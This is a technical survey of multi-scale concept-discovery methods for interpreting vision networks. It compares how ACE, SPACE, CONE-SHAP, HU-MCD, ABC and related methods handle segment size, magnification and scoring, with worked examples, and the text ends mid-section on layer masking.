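# Multi-scale concept discovery in neural vision models

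## Concepts, layers and the meanings of scale

Concept discovery is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they reach their outputs. A discovery method searches a vision network for patterns that the network represents similarly across many images, and presents them to people as an explanation. A pattern may be a stripe texture, a wheel or a street scene. The LENS Project's public website shows the results of such a search in a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It covers each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For "espresso", the site lists black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, each with example crops and an importance score. It flags the handle as a bias, presumably because espresso can also be served in a glass without one.

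A patch of foam may take up a few dozen pixels, while a cup fills most of the photograph. A discovery method needs a way to find patterns of such different sizes, and researchers have chosen incompatible ones. They disagree partly about how networks work and partly because the word "scale" can mean at least four different things.

### From pixels to activation maps and tokens

The earlier discovery methods target convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide over the input, and each filter computes one number at every position. The result is an activation map, a grid of *h* by *w* positions with *c* numbers at each, one per filter. In many layers, the filters move more than one position at a time (the step size is called the stride), so the grid gets coarser with depth. In the final map of a standard ResNet-50,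 neighbouring positions lie 32 pixels apart in the image. The last part of the network turns that map into one score per class, called a logit.

Each value in an activation map depends on a limited part of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer *l* has filters of width *k<sub>l</sub>* and stride *s<sub>l</sub>*, the width in pixels is

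$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Two layers of filters three values wide, the first with a stride of two, give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + (2 × 2) = 7 pixels. Each further layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the strides before it, so the field grows fast. It reaches 212 pixels in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,311 in Inception-v3, and it usually covers the entire input in the newer networks surveyed. However, the formula gives only an outer limit. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the value, and their measured influence follows a bell curve across the field.

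The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead divides an image of height *H* and width *W* into *HW/P*² square patches of side *P*. An image 224 pixels square with 16-pixel patches yields 196 of them. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the paper's smallest model, and the network adds information about the patch's position. These vectors are the patch tokens. One extra vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image. Its final state represents the whole image and is the input to the classifier.

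A transformer's self-attention layers mix information among all the tokens, starting with the first layer. Its receptive field therefore does not widen step by step, and a patch token may already carry information from the opposite corner of the image after a single layer. The architecture does, however, provide separate vectors for the patches and for the whole image.

### What counts as a concept

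*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) describes a concept by a vector inside the network, a set of example images or regions, and an importance score. The vector lets a person test whether a new image or region contains the concept. The examples show what the vector responds to, and the score estimates how much the concept matters to the network's predictions. A concept set is all the concepts that one run of a method returns for a network or for one class.

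This differs from the older and more familiar heatmap, or saliency map, which weights every pixel of one image by its effect on the prediction. Posada-Moreno and colleagues give the example of a network that inspects metal castings. A heatmap may highlight a scratch, but it doesn't show whether the network represents scratches differently from edges, or whether it relies on scratches in other photographs too.

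People can also badly misread heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether each network relied on the caption or on the rest of the picture. Fifty online workers judged the same question from saliency maps. They answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and workers who were wrong were very confident about as often as workers who were right. The experiment covered only two kinds of saliency map, so it does not show that every kind of heatmap is misleading, but it explains much of the interest in concepts.

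No formal definition settles which patterns count as concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and instead list the properties they want: each example should be meaningful on its own, examples of one concept should resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. None of these properties fixes a concept's size, so a patch of texture and an entire car can both qualify.

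### One pinhole, four meanings of scale

Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, used 900-by-900-pixel photographs of metal castings from a real inspection line. The most common labelled defect was the pinhole, a small pore in the metal. Quality-control cameras often view parts from a fixed position, so a hole's size in pixels reflects its size in the metal. The same kind of hole may be normal when small and a defect when larger. For example, a hole 10 pixels across might be harmless, while one 30 pixels across might be a defect.

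*Extent* is how much of the image a concept covers. A 30-pixel square around the defect covers about 0.1% of the photograph, and a 10-pixel square around the harmless hole covers about 0.01%. Here the inspector cares about this difference in extent.

*Magnification* is how much a method enlarges or shrinks a region before feeding it to the network. If a method enlarges a 30-pixel square around the harmless hole to fill a 900-pixel input, the hole becomes 300 pixels wide. If it enlarges a 90-pixel square around the defect to fill the same input, the defect also becomes 300 pixels wide. Apart from some blur, the network receives the same hole twice, at a size that no hole in its training photographs had. Convolutions are not scale-invariant, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues stress, so the activations may be very different from those the original photograph produces. A method that never changes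 the magnification of image content is scale-preserving.

Some methods also change the magnification deliberately. *Aperture* (2026) describes a classifier for satellite images that scores concepts one by one and averages the scores. Small concepts are hard to resolve when a tile of four square kilometres is shrunk to the network's input size, so the classifier also scores each concept in a close-up at that concept's "home scale". It blends the two scores as (1 − α) × full-tile score + α × close-up score, with α between 0 and 1. The full tile preserves the layout of a facility, while the close-up preserves its small components.

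*Depth* is the position of a layer between the network's input and its output. An early layer may register the dark rim of the pinhole, while a late one may register something closer to "defective part". Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of successive layers. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, whereas accuracy for objects rose in the later layers. Depth is not a reliable guide to a concept's size in the image, since a rough metal surface can fill a photograph and still show up at position after position in an early layer.

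*Generality* is how broad a concept's meaning is. "Casting defect" is broader than "pinhole" because it also includes scratches and deformed edges. A more general concept can have a smaller extent than a narrower one. For example, a defect may occupy a thousandth of the image, while the outline of one particular mould, a very narrow concept, may fill it.

### Three steps, and superpixels

Concept discovery methods share the same basic steps, which Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe as choosing a representation from inside the network, mining it for patterns, and scoring the patterns for importance. The first step involves choosing both the layer and what each vector describes, which can be a whole image, a region cut out of it, or a single position in an activation map.

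Methods that cut out regions often use superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar colour. The standard algorithm is SLIC, which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues built as a variant of k-means clustering (*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, 2011). The user chooses the number of superpixels, *q*, and SLIC places *q* centres on a regular grid with spacing *S* = √(*HW/q*), shifting each one slightly to avoid starting on an edge. It then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre whose search window, 2*S* on a side, contains that pixel. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and SLIC repeats the assignment. Ten rounds are enough for most images, and a final pass attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring region.

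"Nearest" combines colour and position:

$$\delta = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here *d<sub>c</sub>* is the difference in colour, *d<sub>s</sub>* is the distance in pixels, and *m* is a compactness setting. Raising *m* makes the regions more compact, but their borders then follow edges in the image less tightly.

*q* is the setting that matters most for scale. On a 900-pixel casting photograph, 50 superpixels are spaced about 127 pixels apart, far more than the size of the defect in the example. A spacing of 30 pixels requires 900 superpixels. So SLIC roughly fixes the size of its regions in advance, using only colour and position and not the network under study.

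### The shared formula

Once a method has collected its vectors, the mining step looks much the same everywhere. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several apparently different methods solve one problem, dictionary learning. Stack the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix *A*. Find a matrix *D*, the dictionary, whose rows are concept vectors, and a matrix *Z* of coefficients for how much of each concept every row of *A* contains, so that *A* ≈ *ZD*:

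$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript *F* and the square stand for the sum of all squared errors. The methods differ in the constraints they place on *Z* and *D*.

In k-means clustering, each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each region belongs to exactly one concept and *D* holds the cluster centres. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows any mixture of concepts but no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can add up but never cancel. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes *Z* from *A* with a small neural network and allows only a few non-zero coefficients per row. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another and of unit length.

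A toy example shows the effect of the constraints. The vector (2, 0) represents "scratch", (0, 2) represents "pinhole", and a region containing a scratch with a faint pinhole beside it has activation (2, 1). With these two vectors as cluster centres, k-means assigns the region to "scratch", the nearer one, and does not record the pinhole. With the same vectors as its dictionary, NMF returns coefficients of 1 and 0.5, which reproduce the activation exactly. An SAE that permits two active concepts can do the same.

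Fel and colleagues compared three of the techniques on the last layer of several networks, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The figures below are for ResNet-50. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images, so lower is better.

| Technique | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
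| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs best, as theory predicts, but it uses every concept for every image, and its concepts are the least stable. It also looks for variation in the data, so it can overlook features that are always present, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. The 2023 paper recommends NMF as the compromise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) conjectures that PCA performs poorly because it lacks a non-linear step. K-means, NMF and autoencoders all compute *Z* from *A* non-linearly and reconstruct *A* from *Z* linearly, and the non-linear step may be essential.

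In tests on four large vision models, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations better than the classical techniques at equal sparsity, but are less stable. Two runs that differed only in their random seed could produce dictionaries whose best-matched concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions.

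### Scoring a concept: TCAV

A pattern can be common in a class without influencing the classification, as grass may be in photographs of St Bernards. The usual test for influence predates automatic concept discovery. Kim and colleagues start with a person's examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's examples.

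Next, take an image *x* of the class under study, with activations *a*(*x*) in that layer, and let *h* be the function that the rest of the network computes from those activations to the class's logit. The slope of *h* in the direction of the concept is ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images *X* for which this happens:

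$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If the slope is positive for 40 of 50 zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each slope, which makes it easy to read but rather coarse. Forty barely positive slopes give the same 0.8 as forty steep ones.

Even a random collection of images produces a vector, and a meaningless direction should score about 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV against many batches of random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer. Automatic methods can use the same score, replacing hand-picked examples with the regions they have mined.

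The 2023 account by Fel and colleagues also covers this step, treating importance as a heatmap over concepts instead of pixels. They vary the coefficients in *Z* and measure how the class score changes. In the penultimate layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so with weights *w*, concept *i* contributes *z<sub>i</sub>*(*d<sub>i</sub>* · *w*), whatever the other concepts do. They prove that several standard attribution techniques rank concepts optimally there, measured by how fast the class score falls when concepts are deleted in order of importance, and by two related tests. Their measures of extraction quality also favoured the last block of a ResNet-50. However, none of those measures shows whether a concept has the right extent, and the last map of that network has one position for every 32 pixels, which is wider than the pinhole.

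### Where the scale comes from

The formula *A* ≈ *ZD* has no term for scale, so the scale of the concepts depends on what the rows of *A* describe. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses the same kind of factorisation to obtain concepts at four scales. It fits dictionaries to one network's representations of full images and of crops at three smaller sizes, with each crop resized to 32 by 32 pixels.

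Researchers have given five main answers to where a concept's scale should come from. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues, takes it from the image, cutting each picture into superpixels of several sizes and resizing every segment to fill the network's input. SPACE, by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, takes it from the photograph's original pixel size, cutting square patches and tiling each one instead of enlarging it. ECLAD, also by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, takes it from the network's layers, stacking their activation maps into one long description of every pixel. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) takes it from the connections between layers, tracing how neurons at successive depths combine into a concept. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), the most recent of the five, proposes learning concepts for patches and for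 whole images separately, then linking each global concept to its local constituents.

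## Segments of several sizes, resized to fill the input

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) segments every photograph both finely and coarsely and pools the segments, because nobody knows in advance whether a classifier relies on the tread of a tyre, the tyre or the whole car. It then groups segments with similar network activations into concepts, whatever their original size, and discards segments that resemble no others. Bad segmentation should therefore do little harm, since a meaningless segment rarely recurs across photographs.

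Ignoring a segment's original size also makes sense because a wheel's width in pixels in an ImageNet photograph depends largely on how far away the photographer stood. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on wheels probably doesn't want separate concepts for near and distant ones.

### From photograph to concept

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 50 training photographs per class. SLIC divided each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts of objects and textures. This gave 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class.

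They chose SLIC for its speed and performance after examining several other superpixel methods. Semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a meaningful category, would produce cleaner segments, but they need more computation, and most cannot segment an image at several resolutions. SLIC's drawback is that some segments are meaningless or contain several things at once.

Inception-V3 takes a square image 299 pixels wide, but segments are small and irregular. ACE crops the segment's bounding box, fills the area outside the segment with grey (value 117.5, which the network treats as zero), and stretches it to the full input size without preserving its proportions. Ghorbani and colleagues stretch the segments because, as Dabkowski and Gal (2017) argue in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, segments have arbitrary sizes but most classifiers accept only one.

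The network then processes each enlarged segment, and ACE records the activations in a late layer called "mixed_8". If *r*(*s*) is the resized version of segment *s*, and *a* gives the activations in that layer, the distance between two segments is

$$d(s,t) = \lVert a(r(s)) - a(r(t)) \rVert_2$$

Previous research had found that such distances in the final layers of ImageNet networks match human judgements of visual similarity well. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that earlier ones were better at grouping colours and textures, later ones were better at grouping objects, and "mixed_8" offered the best compromise.

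K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried affinity propagation, which sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed a second round of merging.

ACE next discards clusters that are unlikely to represent the class. For example, many patches of the same grass from one photograph of a police van may form a tight cluster that is uninformative about police vans. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if it has over 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the photographs, or if it has over 100 segments. These sizes presumably refer to the clusters before ACE cuts them to 40 segments.

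TCAV then scores each remaining cluster, though Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score for concepts would also work.

*CRAFT* (2023), which introduced a later discovery method, criticises ACE for how much information it may lose when it removes outliers, for assigning each segment to only one cluster, and for requiring the user to choose the layer. The first problem seems the most serious for a method presented as covering concepts of every size, because ACE's importance scores don't measure how much the discarded segments mattered.

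### How much each segment grows

If SLIC divides a square photograph of width *W* into *q* equal squares, each has a side of *W*/√*q* and must be enlarged by a factor of √*q* to fill the input. For a photograph 299 pixels wide, the three levels give the following values.

| Segments per photograph | Average side | Share of the photograph | Enlargement | Segments per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77 pixels | 6.7% | 3.9 times | 750 |
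| 50 | 42 pixels | 2.0% | 7.1 times | 2,500 |
| 80 | 33 pixels | 1.25% | 8.9 times | 4,000 |

Real segments are irregular, and their bounding boxes are larger than these squares, so ACE usually enlarges them somewhat less. The enlargement can also differ between the two directions. A strip 20 pixels wide and 90 tall has about the area of a middle-sized segment, but ACE stretches it 15 times horizontally and only 3.3 times vertically, which may make a lamp post look more like a wall.

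The three levels are closer in size than the labels "texture", "part" and "object" suggest. On average, the coarsest segments are only 2.3 times as wide as the finest, and a car that fills half the photograph spans about seven of the coarsest segments. ACE can therefore capture a whole object only when the object is fairly small in the picture. The finest segments make up more than half of the pool and the coarsest only a tenth, so small segments have the most influence on where k-means places its centres.

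ACE takes segments at three levels of size but resizes them all to fill the network's input before clustering, which removes their differences in size. A tyre 77 pixels wide and another 33 pixels wide both reach the network about 299 pixels wide, and the distance *d* depends only on the enlarged versions. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE put two car windows into one concept, as intended, although one was twice the size of the other. Enlarging small segments also gives them a more detailed description. The activation map in "mixed_8" has 8 by 8 positions, so a 33-pixel segment would cover roughly one of them at its original size but covers all 64 when enlarged.

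The network may not respond to the enlarged tyre as it would to the original. Ghorbani and colleagues write that resizing "works fine in practice", but add that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) argue that ACE's preparation of the segments adds noise, distorts proportions and discards information about scale. For the inspector of metal castings, merging holes of different sizes would defeat the purpose of the explanation.

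### What ACE found in ImageNet classes

Many of ACE's results were what a person would expect. The lettering and tyre of a police van were important for recognising the class, but the asphalt beneath it was not. Less intuitively, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for recognising "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys are a plausible shortcut for the network.

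ACE also split complicated objects into parts of unequal importance. In pictures of carousels, it found lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, and the lights mattered more than the seats.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether Inception-V3 could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, including zebras and ocean liners. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. This suggests that a zebra's stripes could be enough for the network to recognize it without its shape. The results are strong evidence that the segments contain information the network uses, although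 they don't show that ACE cut the segments at the right size.

ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. The network may represent these surfaces differently, or ACE may have split a single "ocean" concept unnecessarily. Using 25 clusters for every class makes such splits more likely. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each class, including the segment sizes, since natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes.

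Some concepts were also incoherent, though none was among the five most important in any of the 100 classes. People in the paper's tests generally found the examples of a concept coherent, but we cannot tell from these judgements whether enlarging the segments changed the network's response.

### The same cuts with a different score

CONE-SHAP, the method in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), cuts images almost exactly as ACE does. Like ACE, it produces 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph and resizes each one to the size of the original image. It then uses k-means to group the segments into 20 clusters instead of ACE's 25, based on activations from a late layer that averages over positions.

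CONE-SHAP mainly changes how concepts are scored. ACE gives a concept one score for the whole class, so a steering wheel has the same importance in every picture of a car, even when it isn't visible. ACE also scores each concept separately, although concepts may depend on each other. Li and colleagues give the example of guitar strings, which don't distinguish a guitar from a violin unless the body is visible too.

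They therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The members here are an image's *n* segments. Let *v*(*S*) be the fall in the class's logit when the method masks a set of segments *S*. The value of segment *i* is its average contribution to that fall:

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{j-1}}\sum_{\substack{S \ni i\\ |S|=j}}\big[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

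Suppose masking a guitar's strings lowers the guitar logit by 1, masking its body lowers it by 2, and masking both lowers it by 7. Masking the strings lowers the logit by 1 when the body is visible and by 7 − 2 = 5 when the body is masked, so the strings' Shapley value is the average, (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The body's value is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and the two values add up to 7. Masking one segment at a time would give the strings a value of only 1.

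An image has more than a hundred segments, and the number of possible sets doubles with each one. CONE-SHAP therefore uses only a segment's neighbours, which are those that touch it or belong to the same concept, and samples five of them. A concept's score is the average value of its segments for a class, and the sum of their values for a single image. In one picture of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a score of 0.49. In another, where the window was out of sight, the body was the most important.

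The method enlarges segments to group them, but scores them at their original size in the photograph, with other segments masked. To make a heatmap, it computes one map for each of the three segment sizes and averages them, so the result no longer shows which size mattered.

CONE-SHAP's scores ranked concepts much better than ACE's in a deletion test on 20 classes. Removing the top concept reduced Inception-V3's accuracy to 61% with ACE's ranking and to 34% with CONE-SHAP's. But masking one segment at a time did almost as well, at 35%. Most of the initial gain therefore seems to come from measuring importance by masking, as the test itself does, and none of it comes from dividing the images into better segments.

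### Cutting along the outlines of objects

Superpixels follow colour, so they can divide a shirt at a fold or join a dark dog to its shadow. Their size is also hard to choose. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explain Any Concept* that large superpixels tend to make explanations complete but inaccurate, while small ones tend to make them accurate but incomplete. Their method replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline the objects and parts in a picture. The size of each region depends on what SAM finds, so the user doesn't have to set the number of segments.

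Explain Any Concept works on one image at a time. It treats SAM's regions as concepts and estimates each region's Shapley value by masking other regions, without enlarging any of them. This took more than 24 hours per image with the original classifier, so Sun and colleagues train a small substitute model for each image. The substitute takes a list of visible regions, predicts the features the classifier would compute, and passes them to the classifier's final layer. This reduced the time to about four minutes.

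The method explains a single prediction and does not compare regions across images, so it cannot establish whether the network represents a pattern the same way in other images. It also does not return a concept set in the sense used for ACE. It inherits SAM's mistakes, and Sun and colleagues report signs of weaker performance on some unfamiliar kinds of images.

HU-MCD, a method by Grobrügge and colleagues, restores the missing step. It clusters SAM's regions from 400 photographs per class. It uses SAM's finest division of each photograph and ignores regions that cover less than 1% of the image, so it would discard the pinhole in the casting example, which covers about 0.1%. The number of clusters equals the average number of regions per photograph, so it varies between classes.

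HU-MCD also avoids both enlargement and grey filling. It passes the photograph through the network at its original scale together with a mask, and at each layer after the first it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. The first layer also uses a narrow band around each region, because strict masking there would erase the outline of small objects such as a car tyre. For regions covering more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the mask slightly so that a patch of background does not reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

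### Cutting where the network is active

SAM finds objects that people would recognise, but the network under study may rely on something else. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026) argue that segmenting an image without using the network's activations can split a pattern the network treats as a whole, or add regions it doesn't use. Their method, ABC, uses the activations to guide segmentation.

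ABC starts with 500 photographs per class and takes the activation maps from the network's last convolutional layer, one map per filter. Many filters respond to the same part of a photograph, so ABC groups similar maps and averages each group, which leaves three to eight maps per photograph. SLIC then segments each averaged map, instead of the photograph, at three levels of detail. ABC marks the most active 5% of each map and selects the one segment that best covers this area while leaving out inactive surroundings. It then crops the photograph to that segment's bounding box.

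Each photograph therefore yields three to eight crops, compared with ACE's 145 segments. ABC runs the classifier in a form that accepts inputs of any size, so it does not pad the crops with grey or resize them. It averages the activations over all positions in each crop, and NMF then extracts the concepts. ABC tries different numbers of concepts, between 7 and 20 in the experiments, and keeps the set whose examples resemble each other most. It drops incoherent concepts and can merge near-duplicates, which left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

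In one case, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a volcano as a traffic light. The concept that contributed most showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and ABC located it on the electricity cables in the picture. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few volcanoes near cities.

ABC still removes each crop's surroundings, and its cuts can be no more precise than the activation map, which is coarse in the last layer. The 5% threshold also fixes the size of the active area, whether the pattern is a cable or a cloud of smoke. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds for dropping and merging concepts by judgement, and that ABC does not yet work on vision transformers.

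Keeping the original magnification can also split one concept into two. For "traffic light" in VGG-16, ABC returned two concepts that both showed the body of the light, at different levels of zoom, whereas ACE had merged the two car windows despite a similar difference. ACE enlarges segments to prevent this kind of split, but the methods also use different networks and different ways of grouping, so resizing may not be the only cause.

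## Patches kept at their original size

ACE enlarges small segments, assuming that the network will still represent them as the same thing. SPACE assumes instead that a pattern's size in pixels may be part of what the network has learned. A convolutional filter has a fixed width, so a filter that responds to the rim of a 10-pixel hole may not respond to the same rim stretched to 100 pixels. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that a network learns to tolerate changes in size only if its training images, training process or architecture make it do so. ImageNet's photographs may show wheels at enough different sizes for this, but images from a fixed inspection camera lack that variety.

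SPACE also rejects superpixels in favour of plain squares, whose borders don't depend on what the picture shows. SLIC places superpixel borders along edges, but in industrial inspection the defect is often an edge itself. A superpixel may follow a crack closely and leave out the concrete on either side, and the grey filling then adds a new edge.

### From grid to concept

SPACE slices each photograph of a class into an *n* by *n* grid of patches. One experiment used 210-pixel-wide photographs of cracked concrete. With *n* = 6, each photograph gave 36 patches of 35 by 35 pixels.

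Most patches in an inspection photograph show only background, so SPACE ranks them with Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of one layer, here the last convolutional layer, by how strongly the class score depends on each. It adds the maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. If *G*(*a*, *b*) is the resulting importance of a pixel, the score of patch *P* is

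$$\psi(P) = \frac{\sum_{(a,b)\in P} G(a,b)}{|\{(a,b)\in P : G(a,b) > 0\}|}$$

The denominator counts only pixels with non-zero importance. Suppose one patch has ten pixels with importance 0.9, another has a thousand with importance 0.3, and all their other pixels are at zero. The patches score 0.9 and 0.3, so the first ranks higher, even though its total importance is 9 and the other's is 300. An ordinary average over all 1,225 pixels would reverse the order, with scores of 0.007 and 0.24.

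This rule suits small defects, because a patch with a pinhole isn't ranked lower for being mostly empty. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also expect it to make SPACE more robust to noisy heatmaps. That is less obvious, since a patch with a single stray pixel at 0.95 would outrank both patches in the example. Stretching the map smooths it, so stray pixels are probably rare, but the ranking also can't be very precise, because the last map of a standard ResNet has only about one value per patch here.

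In the experiments, SPACE kept the top 10% of patches, which is three or four of the 36. Before clustering, this removes patterns that the network represents but doesn't use for the class, whereas ACE keeps them through clustering and then uses TCAV to score their importance.

The network still needs an input 210 pixels wide, so SPACE repeats the patch in a six-by-six grid without resizing it. The network processes each tiled image, and SPACE flattens one layer's activations into a vector, which PCA reduces to 30 numbers.

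OPTICS ("ordering points to identify the clustering structure") then groups vectors that lie densely together and leaves out isolated ones. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their 30 numbers. Unlike k-means, OPTICS doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can find elongated clusters. For example, cracks that range from hairline to wide might form one long cluster, which k-means could split into several.

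SPACE scores each cluster with TCAV, changing only the images that the examples are compared with. ACE compares enlarged segments with whole random photographs. A linear classifier could separate those two groups by the grey filling alone, in which case the concept vector would partly describe the filling. SPACE crops random patches of the same size as its examples from photographs of the other classes and tiles them in the same way, so both groups have the same repetition. In tests on industrial photographs, SPACE's concepts generally matched the labelled defects more often than ACE's did.

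### One patch size per run

All the patches in a run have the same size, so searching at several scales takes several runs. Posada-Moreno and colleagues analysed their 900-pixel casting photographs once with *n* = 9 and once with *n* = 18, which gave patches 100 and 50 pixels wide. Each run returned its own concept set, and SPACE has no step for matching concepts between sets.

They warn that the patches must be larger than the features sought. The patches probably need to be much larger, because the grid can cut through a feature. A feature *w* pixels wide at a random place in the photograph has a ((*p* − *w*)/*p*)² chance of falling entirely within one patch of side *p*. For a 30-pixel pinhole, that is 16% with 50-pixel patches and 49% with 100-pixel patches. Otherwise, the hole is split between patches. With enough photographs, the intact holes may still form a cluster, but the casting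 dataset had only 141 photographs of defective parts. Larger patches split fewer holes but include more of the surrounding metal, so they show the concept's extent less precisely.

### How far tiling preserves the activations

Posada-Moreno and colleagues justify tiling by pointing out that an activation depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. If that field lies entirely within one copy of the patch, the activation is the same as in the original photograph. They therefore expect tiling to produce a similar encoding if the tiles are larger than the receptive field needed to encode the important features.

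This condition fails in much of a deep network. In VGG-16, one of the three architectures they tested, the receptive field is 14 pixels wide after the fourth convolutional layer, 32 after the sixth and 40 after the seventh, by the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim. The field is therefore too wide to fit inside a 35-pixel tile from the seventh of the 13 convolutional layers onwards. Even at the sixth, only about 1% of the field's possible positions lie within a single copy of the tile.

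The experiments also used activations from the fully connected layer just before the final class probabilities. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that every output of such a layer depends on all its inputs. The activations therefore depend on all 36 copies, and only a tile as large as the photograph would meet the condition.

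A weaker form of the argument is still plausible. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, so an activation whose receptive field is centred on a copy may depend mainly on that copy. The encoding would then be similar to the original but not identical, and only measurements can show how similar.

Tiling preserves a patch's magnification but repeats its pattern across the whole picture, so one pinhole in a photograph becomes a regular grid of 36. ResNet-18 averages its last activation map over all positions, so a filter that responded only to the pinhole would average roughly 36 times as high as in the original photograph. This may make patches easier to cluster, since the background no longer dilutes the pattern. However, TCAV then tests ordinary photographs with a vector learned from pictures filled with the pattern.

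The copies also meet at five vertical and five horizontal seams. If a crack runs from near the bottom of the patch's left edge to near the top of its right edge, the tiled picture shows a row of broken cracks. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE where real features resemble these breaks. They expect the problem to be rare in quality control, particularly if the network was trained with random crops or mixed images.

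When Balasubramanian and Feizi blanked out a square in a photograph, a ResNet-50 had unusually high activations along the square's border, probably because the abrupt change triggered filters that detect edges. Seams in a tiled picture may have a similar effect. A seam can be strong or almost invisible, depending on how well the patch's opposite sides match. SPACE's random patches have seams too, but these needn't be equally strong, so the comparison may not cancel the seams' effect.

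### Hiding the surroundings

HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, avoids both enlargement and tiling by masking each region's surroundings. Masking is difficult because no fill colour is neutral. For example, blanking out random 16-pixel squares makes ResNets more likely to classify the picture as a maze or a crossword. The shape of the hidden area can also reveal what was there, as a hole shaped like sunglasses does.

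HU-MCD adapts a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi called layer masking. The network processes a picture *x* together with a mask *m*, which is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where it is hidden. A layer *g* with filters *k* values wide becomes

$$(x, m) \mapsto \big(g(\text{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

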